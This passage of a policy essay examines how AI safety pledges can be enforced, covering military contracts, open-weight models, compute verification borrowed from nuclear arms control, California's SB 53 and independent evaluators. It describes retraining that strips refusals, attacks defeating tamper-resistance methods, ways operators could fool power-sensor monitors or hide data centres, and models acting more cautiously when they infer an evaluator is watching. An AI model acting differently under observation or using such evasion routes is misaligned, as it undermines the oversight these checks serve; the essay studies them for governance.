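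OpenAI relied more on deployment architecture. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Trump's order, the company says it will serve its models only from the cloud, run its own filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This replaces a limit on what the model is used for with a limit on where it runs, which a machine can check much more easily.

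The argument has a gap, because a weapon with a network connection could send its data to a model in the cloud. Restricting where the model runs also doesn't prevent surveillance, since an agency can analyse people's records from any data centre. To prevent surveillance, OpenAI depends on its filters, staff and contract. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and an amendment of 2 March added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". To enforce that term, a filter would have to detect whose records were being analysed and what the user intended.

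OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. The company says it keeps full control of its filters, which also leaves it free to loosen them. According to the district court, Anthropic's chief executive called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

Google accepted weaker terms in April. Tom's Hardware reports that its contract says its system shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google can't veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its own settings and filters. Under Google's terms, the government can have the technical controls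 removed, which would leave only the contract's wording to restrict use.

If a stronger mechanism had made Anthropic unable to lift its two restrictions, threatening the company would have been pointless. But the department wanted a model without those restrictions, and it could get one elsewhere. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A mechanism that bound only Anthropic would have kept Claude from being used for the forbidden purposes, but the department could still have used other companies' models for them.

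### Models with public weights

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcing it means finding violators and suing them. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool built on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it couldn't take the model back. Many other models come with open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which don't restrict use.

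The alternative is to change the model before publishing it. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can train the refusals away. Ansari therefore rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately or highly capable person who retrains the model, although it works against ordinary users. (Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's right to close an account, may survive.)

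Some researchers have tried to make models resist such retraining. In TAR, a method Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights to make recovery harder. Its weakness is that the developer has to guess what attackers will do. In the 2025 conference paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat TAR and a similar method. Their results show that a developer's own tests can make this kind of protection look much stronger than it is, though they don't rule out a better method.

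Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

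By the six-operations rule, this retraining takes about 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 would finish in under nine hours at the speed assumed earlier. An attacker would also have to find the text, which may be harder. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool.

Data filtering suits rare knowledge that few harmless users need. It doesn't suit hacking, because a model's skill at finding security flaws comes largely from general programming skill. Removing enough code from the training data to prevent hacking would leave a model that few programmers would want.

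Public weights also limit what filters on served models can prevent. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, was among the models that could produce the demonstration in the Amazon report. Fable 5's new classifier stops it from giving people that help, but they can still get it from Kimi K2.7, where they can remove any filter.

### The same request for defence or attack

Better classifiers would catch more disguised requests, but they can't distinguish between people who send the same request for different purposes. For example, 999 people might ask a model to find flaws in a program so they can repair it, while one person asks so they can break into it. A filter that reads only the request, like the chip described earlier, must either block all of them or allow all of them.

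Anthropic also ran into this problem in biology, where scientists with good or bad intentions would ask for much the same help. It tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The model did better than specialised systems without specific training for the task, and Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

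Context sometimes reveals a user's purpose. The user may mention the victim, or send a series of requests that together look like an attack, which is one reason Anthropic keeps its traffic for 30 days. But careful attackers can leave out the motive and divide the work among several accounts or companies.

A developer can also base restrictions on who the user is rather than on what they want to do. Anthropic's trusted access programme, for example, lifts filters for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Software can check whether an account is on the approved list, but people have to decide who belongs on it, and a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could still misuse a vetted organisation's access.

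### Rules that ignore purpose

One reply is that useful rules don't have to mention purpose. A developer could pledge that certain chips will run only approved models, that a model will never leave the cloud, or that the public will get a model only with its filter on. A guarantee processor could enforce the first pledge by refusing any weights whose hash isn't on a signed list. That would stop stolen models, unfiltered versions and retrained copies from running on those chips.

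This reply is sound but limited, and such rules are probably the best candidates for enforcement in this area. An approved model can still help an attacker or analyse surveillance records, so whoever signs the list has to weigh those uses against the legitimate ones beforehand, for everyone who will use the model. People could also still run smaller open models on ordinary laptops.

Enforcing a narrow rule automatically also requires authentic inputs. The June export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A program could easily apply this rule if it knew each user's nationality, since the user's purpose doesn't matter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July.

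Enforcing even a narrow rule on a government's own machines would require the government's cooperation. The Department of War would have to install chips that run only the models on a list it didn't fully control. In the February talks, when the dispute was only about two contract clauses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the district court.

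## What arms control shows about checking for hidden activity

Every mechanism so far works only on machines that somebody knows about. A developer could obey a compute cap on all its declared chips and still do the forbidden run in a warehouse registered to another company.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades, and researchers who study AI agreements borrow heavily from their experience.

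### Locks, seals and Iraq

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe and worried that someone there might use one without the president's permission. Later versions lock up after too many wrong attempts.

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon blocks unauthorised use in advance, but the government that owns the weapon also controls the code. The lock restrains soldiers and thieves, much as two-person approval restrains an AI company's employees. It would restrain the government too only if another country held part of the code, and no nuclear power has given a rival part of its codes.

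Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, put seals on containers and doors and set up cameras nearby. Anyone with wire cutters can break a seal, but replacing one without the inspectors noticing is hard because they have recorded its unique markings.

In December 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. Other governments knew within days, but North Korea still tested a bomb in October 2006. The seals had worked as intended, but nobody stopped the country from using the material.

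Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections didn't cover. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it.

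The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement it approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice, sometimes within two hours. Inspectors can also swab surfaces, since a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal what happened in a room. An AI agreement that gave inspectors access only to declared data centres would repeat the mistake the protocol was meant to correct.

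### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Even when inspectors have access, the owner may have good reasons not to let them look closely. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that they are real without revealing how they work. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this.

The inspector obtains a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, for example by choosing one at random from missiles in service. The owner then places the reference and the warhead being checked in front of neutron beams, with a grid of detectors behind each. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a certain detector. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, bringing its total to 1,000. The owner loads every other detector to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead produces about 1,000 counts everywhere and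 the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake let 400 neutrons through at that spot, the detector would show 1,100.

The owner might try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which warhead. If one set suits the fake, it has a 50% chance of being placed behind the reference, where the picture won't be blank. Ten rounds reduce the chance of escaping detection to less than one in a thousand.

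This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. It has the same limit as a proof about a committed AI model, because it can't reveal a warhead the owner never brought to the inspection.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from an IAEA framework and divides the work into checking declared uses of large-scale computing and searching for undeclared ones. A developer could lie about what it ran, or truthfully declare something that breaks the rules. It could also do undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a secret one. Inspectors have to guard against all four, because a careful cheat will choose whichever is easiest to get away with. If they would catch 95% of the first three kinds of violation but only 20% of secret data centres, the cheat can build a secret data centre and face only a 20% risk of being caught.

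The paper proposes six layers of evidence: records signed by the chips, network taps, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer would cover all four kinds of violation, so that the system would still work if one layer failed. Satellite images, cameras and visits to suspicious sites would supplement these layers.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They make the pessimistic assumption that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

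### Monitoring a known data centre

A network tap copies or records the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would cover every link between a data centre and the outside world. For each packet, it overwrites the parts of the header that could carry a hidden message, evens out the timing and sends the inspector a hash of the contents. The operator stores the contents. Later, the inspector selects some hashes, and the operator must submit the matching data to a sealed facility, which repeats the computation and checks it against the rules.

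Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. The taps would make it hard to send out the results of a secret training run, but only if guards also made sure that there was no other cable and that nobody carried a drive out. They would not directly prevent the run itself.

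A power sensor could detect the run itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work or sat idle. Software trained only on these recordings then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

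The results are impressive for a method developed without examples of training, but the model was small and the operator didn't adapt to the detector. False alarms could also become a serious problem, since 100,000 chips producing them at the same rate would give inspectors about 11,000 an hour. And the operator could corrupt the original recordings. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the software missed every sample from one of the hidden runs. False alarms didn't increase, so inspectors would have had no warning that the software had stopped working.

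Staff can reveal things that sensors miss. OpenAI credited 287 people for their work on GPT-4. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. With 30 carefully chosen people, the chance would be only 26%. Companies will need fewer people for such work as AI does more of it.

Some of these measures could start soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. They thought that engineers could design and test a version of the guarantee processor suitable for existing chips in under two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as ready to implement.

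Expert estimates for the more ambitious hardware range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. If inspectors found a flaw in the security features of 4 million H100s that software couldn't fix, replacing them at the same price per chip would cost $120 billion.

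### Finding a hidden data centre

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Below that, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

The table combines their estimates with the chip speed assumed earlier. Its last column uses 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be enough to reach the same ability if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for three years.

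| H100s | Approximate power | How the site looks if nobody disguises it | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Obvious to satellites | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for its size | 290 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 107 days |
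| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 3 years |

A cap that inspectors can enforce today might therefore become unenforceable once it is lowered to match, because a site resembling a hotel could exceed the lower cap in less than four months.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one open research project, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 100,000 chips, though hiding it would be difficult. An operator could put the chips in an ordinary industrial building, or claim that the steady power demand came from a cryptocurrency mine.

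Governments seem less likely to hide data centres in more exotic places, such as under the sea, because a mine or a factory would be easier to use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that satellites probably couldn't detect the heat from 100,000 chips about 35 metres under the sea, and that a listening device would have to be within roughly 5–20 kilometres to detect them. But large training runs need frequent repairs, which would be harder to make underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Inspectors would also have a good chance of noticing the construction, because few ships can lay the necessary power cables.

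Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips rather than buildings. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. With inspectors at these few factories, governments could track each new chip to a monitored data centre. They would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement.

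Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI inventory that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. If one organisation had a million chips as fast as H100s and could use them together, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three days.

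### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison between AI and nuclear arms control depends on inspectors being able to track a scarce resource, which is fissile material for bombs and chips for AI. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and limit, because AI is a general-purpose technology. It also argues that American companies would obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would make sure that the Chinese side would not comply.

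The first argument is partly right, because most AI chips do ordinary work and inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. But the IAEA also spends much of its time on material with ordinary uses, such as fuel for power stations. The second argument is a reason to demand inspections rather than rely on each country's courts, but it doesn't show that inspections would fail.

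A more important difference is that each bomb needs its own fissile material, while a developer that secretly trains one model can copy it as often as it likes. A model with a trillion weights would fit in the memory of about 30 H100s, so inspectors who could find every large training site might still miss a small room where someone runs a stolen or secretly trained model.

Computation also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collect on swabs, so inspectors who arrive after it ends may learn little unless the operator kept trustworthy logs.

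Chips are easier to control in other ways. Factories for the most advanced chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium stays usable far longer. A hidden stock of chips would therefore fall behind new ones, though better algorithms would partly make up for this.

Confidentiality is a problem in both fields. According to a War on the Rocks essay about a possible US–China agreement on large training runs, improving one part of verification can make another worse. More detailed monitoring gives more assurance but may expose strategic secrets, and better AI analysis helps inspectors find both violations and secrets.

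### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Tamper-evident equipment shows that someone has interfered with it, while tamper-proof equipment either keeps working as intended despite interference or disables whatever it protects. Proposals for AI differ on which is necessary.

The strongest argument for relying on evidence is that most violators want to stay hidden. As *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out, a secret violator has to get past every seal, sensor, guard and employee every time, while inspectors need to catch it only once. According to the draft, full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely soon, if ever.

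But evidence helps only if somebody can respond in time. The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on how long a country would need to turn material into a bomb, which is about a month for separated plutonium. By that standard, monthly visits would barely be enough for the 29-day run and would be useless for one that takes 26 hours. A live power sensor would be fast enough, but nobody could investigate its 11,000 false alarms an hour. The inspectors would first have to make alarms much rarer and agree with the operator on how to distinguish a fault from cheating.

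Agreements between states are better suited to detecting violations than to preventing them, because few governments would let a rival block their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a rival can see every licence a chip receives but can't refuse one. If a government then broke the agreement openly, nobody could stop its chips, but its rivals could resume their own development. This works only if they learn of the breach before it gives that government a decisive lead.

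The checks needed for a company depend on whether a law backs its pledge. MIRI's *Summary* notes that companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign governments and less willing to break laws, so some of the tools designed for treaties would be excessive. A national regulator can also search a company's buildings, demand its electricity records and order it to stop, so evidence of tampering is usually enough.

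A voluntary pledge has no such regulator behind it. If a company breaks a seal, outsiders can criticise it, but it may decide the advantage is worth that. To bind itself, the company could accept a lock it can't open alone, or let a smart contract take its bond if a sensor stops sending signed readings for more than an hour. Prevention is also more realistic against a company than against a state, because a company usually can't order a chipmaker or an intelligence agency to help it break the lock. Irreversible acts, such as publishing model weights, need to be prevented whether a company or a state might commit them.

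The US–China statements of autumn 2026 were far from either approach. In September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). None of these accounts mentions inspections or any other way to check compliance. Human control of military AI would also be among the hardest promises to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on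 AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

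## Pledges that no machine can check

Some of a developer's most important pledges are promises to use good judgement, so even inspectors who could examine every chip could not check them. These pledges fail the first of the five conditions because no program could apply such a rule.

### Promises about judgement

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The companies choose the thresholds and estimate the risks themselves. They often give these estimates in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic calls some risks "low", describes one type of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", and expects that catastrophic harm from other types is "likely to be mitigated".

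Putting a number on the risk would make the claim clearer but hardly easier to check. Suppose a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a critic estimates it at 20%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the company is right and 80% if the critic is, so it is only weak evidence for the company's estimate. Even five such years would be only about 2.9 times as likely on the company's estimate as on the critic's (0.99⁵ ÷ 0.8⁵).

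Anthropic also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that nothing is missing. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's case on misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", roughly meaning that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Nobody has a complete list of those ways to check the claim against. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

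In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. To check this, someone would have to compare security measures that every company keeps secret and decide, for example, whether stricter limits on staff access make up for looser network limits. Companies that promise only to match each other can also lower their standards together without breaking their promises.

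A promise to report candidly is hard to check because a company can mislead without writing anything false. Anthropic, for example, stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", but Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. A program could compare the public and private figures, but it could not decide which wording was fairer.

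Machines can't fully check spending pledges, even those that contain a number. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team within a year (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). A meter could have measured the team's chip use, but not whether the work was about safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a company promises to spend "enough", someone has to decide how much that is.

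### Timestamps and signatures

Cryptography can still establish what a company said and when. If the company puts a hash commitment to each risk report in a public log, it cannot quietly rewrite the report later.

The same method works for redacted passages. The company adds a long random number to each paragraph of the full report, builds a Merkle tree from the paragraphs and publishes the top fingerprint. In the public version, it replaces each redacted paragraph with its fingerprint. If a court later obtains the full text, it can check whether the company has altered the hidden paragraphs. Readers can also count the hidden paragraphs, but they can't judge whether the company had good reasons for hiding them.

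A digital signature can show that a named officer's key was used to sign a particular text, but not that the officer read the text or believed it. Anthropic's June policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), calls for a law requiring developers to name the officer accountable for their safety framework and certify each year that they have followed it. The force of the officer's signature would come from the penalty for signing something false. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

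A smart contract could penalise a missing signature, but an evasive report would satisfy it as well as a frank one.

### Who can enforce the rest

People have to enforce the parts that software can't, and their powers vary a great deal.

| What binds the company | Who can start enforcement | What evidence they see | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General | Public documents, incident reports, tips and the results of investigations | The company can rewrite its framework; the legislature can change the law |
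| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission | Documents from the company, and its own tests of the model | EU lawmakers for the Act; the Commission oversees changes to the code |
| US securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Public filings at first, internal documents if a case proceeds | Congress and the SEC |
| Trusts and boards | Trustees, directors and some shareholders | Internal information, much of it chosen by management | Usually directors and shareholders |
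| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, but evaluators can publish their findings | Much of what the company's risk staff see | The company, in its agreement with the evaluator |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee who suffers retaliation, or a regulator | Whatever the employee saw at work | The legislature |

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 is a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

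California's law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), though only the Attorney General can sue for it. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

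The penalty is also small. By the formula for safety bonds, a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of detection deters only breaches worth less than $500,000. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another change kept risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view, though the state's emergency office receives confidential summaries.

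Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A similar bill from the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. When a company's legal duty depends on a framework it wrote itself, the company can benefit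 from unclear wording.

The law's defenders can reply that it was never meant to settle what is safe. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a way to produce evidence for later laws while leaving companies to design their own precautions. They think California still needs better outside assessment and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the state's technology department will review the law's definitions every year, according to a California Legislature analysis, but only lawmakers can change them.

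The largest state case so far also uses broader legal claims. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' hacking incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that a state can bring even against a company that has never published a safety framework. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, even an Attorney General may struggle to get the evidence.

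### Europe and investors

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define acceptable risk, justify the definition and proceed only if their models meet it. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the AI Act either way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, which is a much stronger deterrent than California's. But the Commission still has to decide whether the company's definition of acceptable risk was reasonable.

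Securities law applies to what a company tells investors. In November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. If such a filing contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can generally recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

Courts can also assess opinions. In Omnicare (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but it can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A court could therefore examine whether executives believed that a risk was "low" and what evidence they had, without calculating the risk.

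This protection has gaps. Courts often dismiss vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable investor would rely on them, which gives companies a reason to stay vague. A company can also change its safety policy if it tells investors. And securities law compensates investors for financial losses, so shareholders may have no claim if a breach endangers the public but raises the share price.

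### Trusts and boards

Directors can consider things that no automatic rule anticipated, and they can order a company to stop. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a check on the directors because it can choose a majority of the board. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, however, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's formal power may not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

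Outsiders have little power to make a board act. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two, so a member of the public who thinks the company is taking too much risk has no right to sue on those grounds.

### What evaluators can publish

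Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to receive access similar to employees'. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish all the evidence about its models, so evaluators should examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. The arrangement is voluntary, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators.

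METR's 2026 reports show how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment for METR under terms that predated the new access. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

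The assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, had different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

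Companies don't always redact heavily. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research is especially useful to rivals.

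On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, the company declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In its June policy proposal, Anthropic had written that readers of a developer's risk report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about risk as people with full access. Anthropic proposed that standard for developers' own reports, but METR's assessment doesn't meet it, so readers mostly have to trust METR.

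Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies' safety claims are often too imprecise to confirm or refute, so Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate the underlying questions than check the claims. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing lenient ones. Cotra thinks it is useful for rivals to learn from the details, at least when these concern safety methods. Anthropic worries about details that help rivals build more capable models, and some evidence will help with both safety and capabilities.

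### Paying for independence

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can hire someone else next year. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, suggests that this incentive matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

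Anthropic's June proposal includes similar remedies, such as pooled funding and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping". These would probably help, but they might work less well for AI, because an inspector can remeasure a factory's smoke but not whether a risk was "low". The closest equivalent would be to have a second evaluator examine the same evidence, which would require the same access.

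METR avoids the simplest version of the problem because it does not need Anthropic's money. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR still needs Anthropic to grant it access. Anthropic's pledge lets evaluators publish what access they did not get, which would at least make a refusal embarrassing.

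Other evaluators may have closer commercial ties. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a business partnership with it in December 2025. Experts also move between the two sides. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

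Auditors who work closely with a company can lose their independence even if it doesn't pay them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, who calls desks and badges for auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares this worry but insists that auditors need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. However, auditors who talk to staff every day are more likely to befriend them. Rotating auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

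The models may also respond differently to auditors. Krywko reports that the evaluator Transluce found models somewhat more cautious when they inferred that their users worked for AI companies. An evaluator with a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would.

Anthropic's proposal would let regulators act on an evaluator's judgement without making their own. An agency could go to court only over listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The court could then stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. This would limit the agency's discretion, but the evaluator would become an oracle, a source whose findings can trigger enforcement, so companies would have a stronger reason to influence those findings.

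### Employees who speak up

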